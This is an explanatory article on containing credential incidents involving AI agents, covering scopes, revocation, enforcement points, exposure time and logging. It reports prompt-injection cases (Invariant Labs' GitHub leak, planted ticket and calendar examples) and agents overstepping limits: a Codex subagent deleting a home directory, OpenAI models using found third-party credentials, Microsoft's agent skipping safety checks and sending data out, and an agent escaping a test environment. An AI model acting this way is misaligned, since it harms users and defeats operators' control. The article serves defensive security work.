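# Graduated containment of credential incidents involving AI agents

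## Agents, credentials and the three kinds of credential incident

Graduated containment is a way of responding to a security incident in steps. When someone steals or misuses an AI agent's credentials, the agent's operator can leave it running, restrict it to varying degrees, or shut it down. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools to act on other systems. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a key, token or certificate. A credential incident occurs when someone steals a credential that an agent holds or can reach, or when anyone, including the agent, uses such a credential beyond its purpose.

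### A support agent and its credentials

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent that reads tickets in a helpdesk system, looks up customer accounts in a database, sends messages to customers and issues refunds through a payment provider. When a customer reports that a parcel never came, the agent's software passes the ticket to the model with a description of the available tools. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the account lookup and a customer number. The model cannot reach the database itself, so the software reads the tool call, attaches a credential, sends the request and adds the answer to the model's input for the next turn. This process repeats for the refund and the message to the customer, until the model replies without a tool call.

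The simplest credential in this set-up is the API key, a fixed string that the software sends with every request. The shop has one key for the model provider and another for the payment provider. *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an API key does not prove who is using it. Any person or program that gets hold of the key can call the service.

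A credential's scope is the set of operations and data it permits. The shop's agent only needs to issue refunds, but the developer gave it a payment key that can also make new charges and export every past transaction, because a key with full rights was quicker to set up. Some fixed strings can be given a narrower scope. GitHub's *Keeping your API credentials secure* tells users to give a personal access token only the minimum scopes and to set an expiry date. NIST's description of API keys in general as broad and unscoped is therefore a bit too sweeping for fixed strings as a class. Scope largely determines the blast radius, which is the harm still possible with the access that remains.

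The helpdesk system uses OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access. Its token issuer gives the agent's software an access token and a refresh token. The access token permits only reading tickets and sending messages, and it expires after an hour. The software sends the refresh token only to the issuer, to get the next access token. SC Media's *Why AI agents need an identity model not just an API key* rates this arrangement as closer to what agents need than static keys, because the tokens have a limited scope and lifetime. But they are still usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A thief can use a stolen access token for at most an hour, but may be able to use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens until someone cancels the refresh token. Tokens can also last far longer than an hour. According to Okta, attackers in the Salesloft Drift theft used months-old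 OAuth tokens to get into more than 700 organisations.

The shop created a service account for the customer database. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person and has its own credential and permissions. It would have been easier to lend the agent an employee's login. NIST says this practice is common and objects to it because it destroys accountability, since the database would record everything the agent did as the employee's actions.

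The model seldom needs to see any of these strings, since the software attaches them, but an agent that can open files can often read them anyway. NIST notes that keys and tokens tend to be stored unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

### Theft, misuse and found credentials

In a theft, an outsider holds a copy of the credential. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of a theft it suffered in March 2026 (METR, 2026). A METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server that held an API key for METR's general account with a model provider. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the app, which the researcher had largely left an AI to write, had a flaw that silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone could get in. METR suspects that the attacker found the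 server by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key, then added an SSH key to the server to be able to return.

The attacker used the stolen key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no money because the model's developer had granted the credits for free, but the lack of a bill was also part of the reason nobody noticed. At the time, there was no way to set a spending limit on such a key. METR's staff were used to very large token volumes and frequent spurious rate-limit errors, and the internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users.

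A company that pays its own model bill would probably notice the theft sooner, but it might still be too late. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) relays a case from Google's threat researchers in which a thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that resells stolen model access for about $60 a month. In October 2026, attackers broke into the hosting platform Railway and searched its customers' stored settings for variables whose names matched AI provider keys. Railway estimated the resulting usage at US$740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes one criminal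 server that held more than 23,800 harvested secrets.

Most of these thefts were for model access, and the harm is the bill for that usage. But anyone who copies the shop's payment key can issue refunds and export transactions without going through the agent.

In a misuse incident, the agent does damage with its own credential, which has not been leaked or stolen. One cause is prompt injection, text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For the support agent, this could be a ticket containing a paragraph, disguised as shop policy, that tells it to refund every order on the account. Invariant Labs demonstrated prompt injection on GitHub using demo repositories. The researchers planted a malicious issue in a public repository and let an agent with valid access to the owner's private repositories read it. The agent then put private information into a pull request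 on the public repository, where anyone, including the attacker, could read it.

Misuse can happen without an attacker. RockCyber's *Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026) recounts a July 2026 incident with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to clean up one project directory, and a subagent (a second agent to which the first had handed part of the job) deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to full filesystem access that the user's request had never authorised. RockCyber also cites a benchmark of 600 harmless productivity tasks in which agents that passed work down through three levels of hierarchy had an unauthorised-action rate of 19.8 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for one level and below 1 per cent for agents working as equals. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) adds more ordinary causes: a scope that was too wide, an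 ambiguous instruction, or a model provider that changed the model's behaviour in a set-up that used to work. Kovrr sells governance software for agents and has an interest in the problem looking large, but the causes it lists are plausible.

In the remaining kind of incident, the agent uses a credential that nobody meant it to have. A customer of the shop might paste a password into a ticket, or an engineer might leave an administrator's token in an internal note that the agent can search. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may come across orphaned credentials and use them to widen its access. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, the models also found and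 used publicly exposed credentials, affecting four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's technical report confirms that agents used third parties' credentials to further the attack. The deletion of data at the software company PocketOS was also an incident of this kind.

### Why the kind decides the response

An operator under pressure will either restrict the agent or change the credential. Each response works completely against one kind of incident and fails against another. Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires, and rotation means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one.

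| Response | An outsider holds a copy | The agent misuses its own credential | The agent uses a credential it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or restrict the agent's software | No effect on the outsider | Stops or limits the misuse | Stops or limits the agent's use of it |
| Rotate the agent's credential, same scope | Stops the outsider | No effect | No effect |
| Cut the scope of the agent's credential | Limits the outsider and the agent | Limits the agent | No effect on the found credential |
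| Revoke the found credential | Does not apply | Does not apply | Closes this route, perhaps not others |

Suppose the shop notices odd refunds and switches the agent off. If a thief has the payment key, the refunds continue, and customers lose support as well. If the shop instead rotates the key but the cause was a poisoned ticket, the agent's software picks up the new key, the model reads the same ticket again, and the refunds resume.

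Kovrr is right that revoking a credential stops future actions. An agent without a payment key cannot issue refunds, whatever the model produces. But revocation cannot undo the refunds already made or fix the cause, so the problem returns as soon as the operator issues a replacement with the same scope. RockCyber's stronger claim, that for an agent acting within its valid scope "revoking the credential often does nothing", is wrong if taken literally. It does hold for rotation, which is what many teams actually do when they say they have revoked a key.

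Found credentials are also awkward because the agent's operator may not own them. The shop can revoke its own engineer's token, but if the agent used a customer's password, the shop has to tell the customer and wait for the customer to change it. Until then, the shop can only limit which files the agent can read and which systems it can reach.

Real incidents can also involve more than one kind. METR's began when an agent gave away a key it legitimately held, and became a theft when the attacker obtained the key. Stopping the agent then would not have ended the theft. Rotating the key would not have ended it either if the new key had gone onto the same server, because the attacker could still get in. METR stopped the server, copied its disk for forensics, rotated every credential on it, revoked all of the researcher's access, and copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop.

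To tell theft from misuse, the shop can compare the tool calls logged by the agent's software with the requests logged by the payment provider. If the provider logged forty refunds and the agent's software logged twelve, somebody else is using the key. If both logged forty, the agent made them. An action under a credential that isn't on the shop's list of what the agent holds suggests that the agent found the credential. The comparison depends on accurate logs, and an intruder on the agent's server may be able to alter them. Network addresses are even weaker evidence. Biometric Update reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, watched an attacker work from inside a victim's cloud environment, where requests could be sent from legitimate addresses.

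### Containment in the incident-response cycle

Containment limits harm during an incident, before responders have removed the cause. NIST's 2012 guide, SP 800-61 Revision 2, divides incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment gives responders time to work out a proper remedy. Eradication then removes the cause, for example by deleting malware or disabling breached accounts, and recovery returns systems to normal operation.

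Revision 2 tells organisations to prepare a separate containment strategy for each major type of incident, and gives six criteria for choosing one:

- potential damage to resources and theft of them
- the need to preserve evidence
- service availability
- the time and resources that the strategy takes
- its effectiveness, with partial and full containment as the examples
- its duration, from an emergency workaround of four hours to a permanent solution

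For the shop, the first criterion mostly concerns refunds and customer data, and the third concerns tickets that nobody answers while the agent is off. Graduated containment would have to fit under the fifth, but the guide mentions partial and full containment only in a parenthesis and defines neither. It states more clearly that an organisation that knows of a compromise and lets it continue may be liable if the attacker then attacks others. It also warns that containment can itself cause damage, as when a malicious process loses its network connection and responds by wiping the disk.

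Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the guide from scratch as revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which replaces the old one. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and teams usually resolved them in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. So they drop the self-contained four-phase cycle and spread incident response across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Containment falls under Respond.

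Nelson and colleagues no longer list the six criteria. They suggest choosing containment measures by the type of incident, by risk factors such as how critical the asset is and how recoverable the damage, and by how long the measure will last. Their containment entry no longer mentions partial and full containment. It now says that organisations should consider letting security tools carry out some containment automatically, provided that incident handlers can still choose and perform actions by hand. They say that technical detail now changes too quickly for a static publication. That is a fair reason, but the new text gives an operator in the middle of an incident less guidance than the 2012 text did. AWS still lists the old criteria in its incident-response guide.

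Guidance specific to AI is thinner. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, maps AI incidents onto revision 3. For agents, it recommends disabling tools, tightening authorisation and checking for least privilege; elsewhere it mentions revoking leaked keys and putting a human in the loop. These measures are sensible, but the framework doesn't rank them by severity. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) was still seeking public comment in February on how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

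### Five containment modes

A containment mode is a level of restriction under which an agent runs during an incident. Five modes cover the range between partial and full containment, which NIST left undefined. All five specify what the agent may do, so they restrict someone who has stolen the credential only if the enforcement point, the component that refuses requests, applies the same limits to anyone who presents it.

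- In observation, the agent keeps all of its access while the operator records more of what it does and stands ready to step in.
- In read-only operation, the support agent can still read tickets and look up accounts, but it can change nothing and send nothing.
- Under human approval, the agent goes on working, and each sensitive action, such as a refund, waits until a person allows it.
- With particular tools or scopes disabled, the agent loses refunds altogether, say, and keeps the rest of its job.
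- In full disable, the operator stops the agent and revokes every credential it holds.

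## Where a restriction is enforced and how fast it takes effect

An online shop's support agent is about to refund a customer $40 for a lost parcel. The model's refund call goes first to the agent's software, then to a tool gateway (a server that all tool calls pass through), and finally to the payment provider. The shop could try to block refunds at any of these places. Where it does so determines whether the block also stops someone who has stolen the agent's credential, and how many refunds go through before the block takes effect.

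The shop's payment key was originally a fixed string. Suppose the payment provider has since switched the shop to OAuth tokens, like those the helpdesk system uses, so the path now also includes a token issuer.

### The path of a refund

The easiest measure is a prompt instruction to stop issuing refunds. The model will usually comply, but if it doesn't, no later step enforces the instruction. The software attaches the token to the refund call and the provider pays. A ticket containing malicious instructions makes this more likely, because its text enters the same input as the shop's instruction.

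In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why a prompt is not an enforcement point. A model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its compliance against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a decision to allow or refuse. They accept that training models to rank instructions by source makes unauthorised tool calls rarer. This training is useful, but something else still has to refuse the unauthorised calls that remain.

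Microsoft has published failures of this kind from its own Azure SRE Agent, which manages cloud systems, and it has little reason to exaggerate them. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory. In another case, the agent could not read a screenshot, so it posted the test image to a public text-recognition service, even though its prompt forbade sending data out. No attacker was involved in either case.

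The agent's software is the first place where a refund can be blocked. It receives the tool call before it attaches a credential, and it can drop the call because of the tool's name, the amount or the number of refunds that hour, or hold it until a person approves. It can also check the call against the customer's ticket and block a refund for order 990 if the customer wrote about order 1182. But it can block only the calls that pass through it. A thief with a copy of the token sends refunds straight to the provider, and even the agent may have another route. Microsoft, for example, recently closed a gap in which an action blocked through one tool was still possible through a different channel. Whatever software the shop uses, the agent must have no control over how credentials are issued, or it could undo a restriction by obtaining fresh access.

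The tool gateway runs separately from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with. It can refuse requests by address, operation, object and amount, such as every refund above $50. It usually doesn't have the ticket, so it can't distinguish a $40 refund for the wrong order from one for the right order. Whether the gateway stops a thief depends on where the shop keeps the token. If the agent's software holds the token, a thief can copy it and bypass the gateway, unless the provider accepts requests only from the gateway. If only the gateway holds the token, a thief who gets into the agent's machine finds no token to copy.

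Microsoft uses the second arrangement. Programs in the agent's sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) get a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with a real credential after checking the request. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. Credentials that an agent finds are harder to control because they can arrive as ordinary data. Microsoft's agent came across a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder that it was off limits. The company is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it. A gateway that blocks unlisted destinations also limits where an agent can use a credential it has found.

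The token issuer acts before the refund, when the agent's software asks for a token. It can refuse the request or grant a token with a smaller scope, a shorter life or a single permitted target. Scopes are fairly coarse, so an ordinary one might permit refunds but cannot limit them to the order in a particular ticket. Refusing new tokens stops the agent and the thief only when their current tokens expire, and it does not affect credentials from other issuers.

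The payment provider is the target system, where every refund has to happen. If it blocks refunds under a given credential, neither the agent nor the thief can use that credential to issue them. But the provider often sees only the credential, so it cannot distinguish legitimate refunds from those caused by a poisoned ticket. For a found credential, the block has to come from whichever system that credential opens.

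| Place in the path | How finely it can refuse | Stolen copy | Agent misuses its own credential | Agent uses a found credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Cannot refuse | No effect | Makes misuse rarer | Makes use rarer |
| Agent software | Tool, amount, link to the ticket | No effect | Stops it | Stops it only on routes the software controls |
| Tool gateway | Address, operation, object, amount | Stops it if the thief cannot go around | Stops it | Stops it if all outbound traffic passes through |
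| Token issuer | Scope, lifetime, target | Stops renewal | Limits it from the next token | No effect on other issuers' credentials |
| Target system | Operation and object for each credential | Stops it | Stops it, along with honest use | Stops it if that system's owner acts |

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a check closer to the model has more context but less control over the action. In their constructed example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains text asking it to email salary data to an outside address. A guard that tracks the source of each piece of text can refuse both the salary lookup and the email because they lie outside the task, even if it doesn't recognise the text as an attack. A gateway at the mail service can check only the token, which is valid, and the recipient, which is external, so it must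 either block all external mail or let this message through.

They conclude that a system needs several enforcement points, which is sensible for normal operation. When a token is stolen, though, the shop should start with the target system, since every request made with that token has to pass through it.

### Five operations on a credential

The operator can revoke a credential, let it expire, change the rights behind it, issue a narrower one or add an explicit deny. These options differ mainly in how they affect existing copies of the credential.

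*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard procedure for revoking tokens. The client, here the agent's software, sends the token to a revocation address at the issuer. An issuer that follows the standard must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens. If it supports both, revoking a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant. However, an issuer that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and anyone holding the refresh token can then get another access token. The shop should therefore always revoke the refresh token.

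An operator who pastes the wrong string when revoking a token also gets an apparent confirmation, because the issuer returns the same success code for an invalid token as for a successful revocation. In *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook*, Nakash (2026) advises responders to verify that the revocation took effect, because refresh tokens and cached sessions can survive an incomplete one. In a cached session, a service checks a token once and then keeps its own login open. Nakash's company sells agent security, but following this advice doesn't require buying anything.

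Expiry needs no action from anyone, but it can be slow. AWS gives users temporary credentials that last an hour by default, and an administrator can raise that to 12 hours. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who has a working refresh token. A fixed API key may have no expiry date, in which case it works until someone revokes it, and organisations can be slow to replace leaked secrets.

The shop could instead issue the agent a narrower token that permits looking up transactions but not refunding them. The agent can no longer issue refunds as soon as its software drops the old token. This is enough to stop misuse by the agent if it cannot reach the old tokens. After a theft, the shop also has to revoke the old tokens, because issuing a new one does not stop a thief from using them. The old refresh token keeps the scope of the original grant, so whoever holds it can request the wider access again.

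Changing the rights behind an unchanged credential avoids this problem. On AWS, a program can take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for it. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, an edit to the role's policy affects every credential associated with the role, including those issued before the edit. An edit that removes the permission to issue refunds therefore removes it for both the agent and the thief, though both still hold the credential.

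These changes can be narrow. SecurityBrief reports a Google Cloud example that limits a service account to two database tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Administrators can also restrict a role to weekday business hours. Of the five operations, this one suits graduated containment best, but it requires the target system to look up current rights on each request. Rights written into the token last as long as the token does.

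An explicit deny is a rule that forbids an action even where another rule allows it. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to add a rule that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before a chosen time. The rule doesn't affect anyone who takes on the role later, so the agent's software can log in again and continue, but so can a thief who still has a way in, as METR's attacker did.

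The operator needs permission to attach that rule, which is worth checking before an incident. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* suggests preparing the rule in advance with the user left unspecified, so that during an incident the operator only fills in whom to block. This saves time and makes a drafting error that locks out the wrong people less likely.

### How the target system learns of a revocation

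Lodderstedt and colleagues distinguish two designs of access token. The issuer of a self-contained token writes the expiry time and permissions into it and signs it. The target system checks the signature with the issuer's public key and reads the permissions without contacting the issuer. This local validation is fast, but a revocation recorded at the issuer does not reach the target system. The other design is a handle, a string that the target system must ask the issuer to interpret.

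*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), published as RFC 7662, standardised how a service checks with a token's issuer that the token is still active. When the agent presents its token, the payment provider sends it to the issuer. If someone has revoked the token, the issuer reports it as inactive and the provider refuses the refund. The issuer's response can also include the token's scopes, so an issuer could in principle reduce an agent's rights without replacing its token.

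The target system may cache the answer to avoid asking every time, but a revoked token then keeps working until the cached answer expires. Richer says that highly sensitive environments can turn this caching off, but that doing so increases traffic and server load. Turning it off seems worthwhile for refunds, since a shop makes far fewer refunds than lookups.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, supports neither standard, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which accompanies a white paper from the security firm ERNW. On their own, disabling an account and revoking its sessions cancel only the refresh tokens, so an ordinary access token that an attacker already holds can work for up to another 90 minutes. Microsoft says it does not offer introspection because an extra round trip for every request would not scale.

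Microsoft instead has the issuer notify target systems when something changes. The standard for such notices is *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). It defines messages for events such as a revoked session or a change to a credential, risk level or token claims (the statements in a token, such as the holder's role). In one example, the issuer tells a service that the role in an existing token is now "ro-admin", presumably a read-only administrator. The specification covers "human or robotic users", so it could apply to agents. The receiving service still has to act on the message, which does not itself block any request.

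The Shared Signals and CAEP specifications became final in September 2025, after more than six years of work (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these messages. Its use cases cover revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in whether a device meets security policy. They do not cover changed token claims, the event most useful for reducing an agent's rights without cutting it off.

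Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, has limited coverage. Insinuator's researchers obtained tokens for 780 Microsoft services and could inspect 740 of those tokens. Only 33 of those, about 4.5 per cent, were marked for continuous access evaluation. Azure's main management interface, secrets store and file storage showed no sign of support.

Where the mechanism worked, it cut access much sooner than waiting for the token to expire. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut access within 10 to 40 seconds, Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data, took from seconds to several minutes. A rule about network location took effect immediately in every run. These figures are rough, because the researchers measured each combination of service and event only three times and tested the token only every ten seconds. Microsoft warns of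 delays of up to 15 minutes.

Agents often run under program identities, for which continuous access evaluation is even more limited. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles for the customer. The revocation events are disabling the identity, deleting it or finding it at high risk. None of them removes just one permission, so an operator cannot use them to remove only an agent's write access.

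Continuous evaluation cuts off access faster, but Microsoft also lets tokens under it last up to 28 hours. Microsoft maintains that this does not weaken security. Insinuator disagrees, because a stolen token that triggers none of the listed events could work for most of that time. The client also chooses whether to request this kind of token, so someone with a stolen refresh token could request one that the events don't affect. Given the gaps in coverage, Insinuator's argument is stronger, although only 7 of the 33 services issued the longer-lived tokens. A sign-in frequency rule brings their lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes.

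Changes to rights also take time to spread. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of two minutes for a policy edit, and potentially seven minutes or more. Changes to group membership take several minutes, potentially hours, and Google Cloud notes that removals generally take longer than additions. Containment depends on removing access quickly, so editing the policy itself is the better option when time is short. At Microsoft, changes to groups and access policies can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, though some policy updates now take two hours.

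| Change | Time to take effect |
|---|---|
| Revocation, target asks the issuer each time | Next request |
| Revocation, target stores the issuer's answers | Until the stored answer lapses |
| Revocation, ordinary Entra access token | Up to 90 minutes, as Insinuator reports |
| Continuous evaluation at Microsoft | Seconds to about 5 minutes in Insinuator's tests; up to 15 minutes by Microsoft's account |
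| Edited policy at Google Cloud | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or more |
| Changed group at Google Cloud | Several minutes, potentially hours |
| Changed group or access policy at Microsoft | Up to a day |

### Exposure time

The time to take effect is one part of the period in which someone can do harm with a credential:

exposure time = detection + decision + time to take effect

Detection runs from the first misuse until someone notices it. Decision runs from there until the operator makes the change.

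Suppose the payment provider validates tokens locally and each token lasts 60 minutes. The shop revokes a stolen token ten minutes after it was issued, but the provider never learns of the revocation, so the token can work for 50 more minutes. At one call per second, the thief could make 3,000 calls in that time. If tokens lasted five minutes, the thief could make at most 300 calls after the revocation, even with a token issued just before it. Both figures assume that the shop has also cancelled the refresh token.

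One call a second is slow for a program. The thief in the Google case made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, an average of over 17 a second. At that rate, a thief could make more than 52,000 calls in 50 minutes and about 5,200 in five. A payment provider would probably limit the rate well before that, but far fewer than 5,200 refunds would be enough to do serious damage.

Total exposure also includes the time the shop takes to notice the theft and decide what to do. In this case, the thief has been renewing access with a stolen refresh token, and the shop takes 20 minutes to notice and another 15 to decide. When it revokes everything, the latest one-hour access token is ten minutes old and keeps working for another 50 minutes, so the total exposure is 20 + 15 + 50 = 85 minutes. With five-minute tokens, it is at most 40 minutes. Shortening the tokens further could then save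 at most five minutes, while noticing sooner could save up to 20.

The theft from METR is an extreme case of this. The attacker used the key for three weeks, and 50 minutes is less than 0.2 per cent of that. Short-lived tokens help most when detection is fast. They also help when nobody detects the theft, if the thief copied only an access token and cannot renew it.

Microsoft experimented with very short tokens and found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. Its users were people in applications such as Outlook, whereas an agent's software can renew a token without interrupting anyone. But if tokens last five minutes, an outage at the issuer stops every agent within five minutes. That is probably acceptable for a refund agent, because refunds can wait. An agent that keeps a hospital's systems running might need longer tokens and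 a target system that checks with the issuer.

### Shared credentials and sub-agents

Suppose the shop's checkout page also uses the payment credential, which could originally make new charges as well as refunds. Revoking it would stop the thief, but also prevent every customer from paying. The AWS deny rule for older sessions is similarly disruptive because it applies to all users of a role. AWS says that they must all authenticate again and request new credentials. An operator who expects this disruption will hesitate, which lengthens the decision part of the exposure time. If each agent has its own credential, the operator can restrict one agent without affecting the checkout.

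The reverse problem occurs when one agent product has many separate credentials. Nakash gives the example of an integration installed in 40 accounts, where revoking one grant leaves 39 identical exposures. Disabling the whole integration is broader and may be the better choice during an attack. Suspending the underlying user or service account is even less targeted, and Nakash thinks responders often do this too early.

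Sharing the agent itself also causes problems. If readers, operators and administrators all use one agent with one powerful identity, a reader can get it to do things the reader has no right to do, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Microsoft's answer is that the system may narrow a caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. An incident mode should follow the same rule, so that a restricted agent doesn't regain the ability to issue refunds whenever an administrator talks to it.

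Sub-agents make credentials harder to trace. The support agent might hand refunds to a second agent and give it the same token. A restriction at the payment provider then covers both, but the second agent has all of the first agent's rights, including ones it does not need. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices and a message in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform they examined, a collaborating agent runs under permissions granted to the role rather than a narrower version of what the user delegated.

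Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuit can prevent this because they let a holder add conditions but never remove them. The support agent could make a copy of its refund token that works only for order 1182, up to $40, for five minutes, and give the sub-agent only that copy. But the payment provider has to be able to interpret the conditions, and agent systems don't yet share a vocabulary for them.

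Revoking the first agent's credential may not stop a sub-agent that has its own, because the cascade described in the revocation standard covers only tokens from the same grant. Surapani and colleagues count the revocation of sub-agents, cached data and pending calls among the unsolved problems. In a case they constructed, an agent in one company delegates to an agent in another, and revocation does not reach the second company's agent at all. For now, the operator has to keep a list of sub-agents and their credentials and restrict each one. The operator may also need to separately cancel a refund already queued at the payment provider.

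### Registered, active, suspended, retired

Such a list should also record the status of each agent. Surapani and colleagues propose four lifecycle states:

- A registered agent has a recorded identity, owner and set of permitted tools.
- An active agent is at work with valid credentials.
- A suspended agent has lost its access for now, but its identity and records remain.
- A retired agent is out of service for good, and its records still remain.

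The main benefit is that nobody confuses revoking an agent's access with deleting the agent. If the shop deletes the support agent's identity, it may no longer be able to tell which refunds that identity made. Suspending the identity stops its access while preserving that evidence. Surapani and colleagues' reasons for revoking access include a leaked credential, abnormal call patterns, signs of prompt injection and a change of model. They would also require fresh approval when an agent gains a new tool, since this can expand what the agent can do without any change to its code.

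None of the four states is specifically for an agent working under restriction. Four of the five containment modes, from observation to disabled tools, leave the agent active, and only full disable suspends it. The operator therefore needs to record the mode alongside the state. Otherwise a colleague may see that an "active" agent lacks refund rights, assume this is a fault and restore them.

Restoring a suspended account also takes time. Microsoft says that when an administrator disables an account and soon re-enables it, the typical delay is 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange. A brief precautionary shutdown can therefore disrupt the shop's work for most of an hour.

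## Observation: letting the agent run under closer watch

Observation changes only the monitoring. The agent's software logs more, alerts fire at lower thresholds, and a named member of staff follows the agent's actions and has authority to restrict it. The shop might choose this mode after a single odd refund that could easily be an ordinary mistake. A precautionary shutdown can lose most of an hour of work, whereas observation uses only staff time and storage. But observation prevents no harm by itself, because a thief or a misled agent can still do everything it could do before.

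Organisations easily neglect to assign staff to read the extra logs, which in effect leaves the agent unsupervised. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a breach at WorkOS, a developer platform, in which a security researcher's agent escaped its test environment and got into an internal sales application. WorkOS acknowledged that it was late to detect the unauthorised requests.

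### What to record

The records have to show whether the shop is dealing with a stolen credential, an agent misusing its own, or an agent using one it found. Comparing the number of refunds in two logs is a rough test, because retries and timeouts can make the counts differ even when nothing is wrong. If the agent's software attaches a unique number to each refund request and the payment provider logs it too, the shop can match refunds one by one. Any refund without a matching tool call probably came from someone else.

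CoSAI recommends expanding telemetry to include prompt logs, content filters and traces of tool use. For a credential incident, the shop needs at least these records:

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and credential | The agent's service account and the number of its key | Whether the agent was supposed to hold this credential |
| Session | One ticket's run, including any sub-agents | Which actions belong together |
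| Tool call with arguments | Refund, order 1182, $40 | Whether the agent requested what the provider carried out |
| Retrieved documents | The ticket text as the model received it | Whether someone planted an instruction |
| Source address | The network address behind each request | Where else the same party has been |

The shop should store the full text of each ticket, since an attacker may edit or delete the original. It can't rely on rerunning the ticket to find out what happened, because a model may produce a different tool call from the same input.

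More logging also creates more places for secrets to leak. Tool arguments and retrieved documents can contain passwords, so the software should replace any credential with a fingerprint, a short code computed from it with a secret key. Staff can then see that two requests used the same credential without being able to use it themselves.

The target system's log is the best check on the agent's own log, because a thief's requests appear there too. Microsoft lists the useful log fields for Azure Key Vault, its cloud store for passwords and keys: the identity that made a request, the operation, the address of the secret requested, and whether the request succeeded. A payment provider's log should have equivalent fields for refunds, and the shop should find out before an incident how quickly it can get that data.

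Attackers vary their source addresses to get past simple blocking, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), so a source address is poor evidence that activity is innocent. Addresses are still worth recording, because one known bad address can help investigators find other victims. After a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 stole application credentials from the software company ConnectWise, the security firm Huntress searched for sign-ins from the attacking address. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Huntress found activity at almost 1,000 organisations and successful sign-ins at more than 300 of them.

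### Preserving evidence before a change of mode

Changing the mode can destroy evidence. If the shop restarts the agent's software with a narrower token, it may lose the session held in memory, including the text the model was working from. If it edits a role's policy, it may overwrite the record of what the agent could do at the time. Before the change, the shop should copy:

- the session transcript, with the system prompt and everything the agent retrieved
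- the agent's long-term memory, where an injected instruction may persist into later sessions
- the model version, tool definitions and policies in force
- a list of live tokens and sub-agents
- logs from the helpdesk, the database and the payment provider, some of which may delete old entries within days
- the disk of the machine that runs the agent, if an intruder may have been on it

The copies belong in storage that none of the agent's credentials can reach. Otherwise an intruder who has those credentials could alter the evidence.

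The shop may be losing money while staff make copies. It can usually avoid this by placing the first restriction at the payment provider, which stops the refunds without touching the agent's machine, memory or session. Staff only need to save the old policy beforehand. If an intruder may be on the machine, it is safer to take a disk snapshot before the block, because a malicious process might react to a refused payment by wiping the disk.

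### Rules that log without blocking

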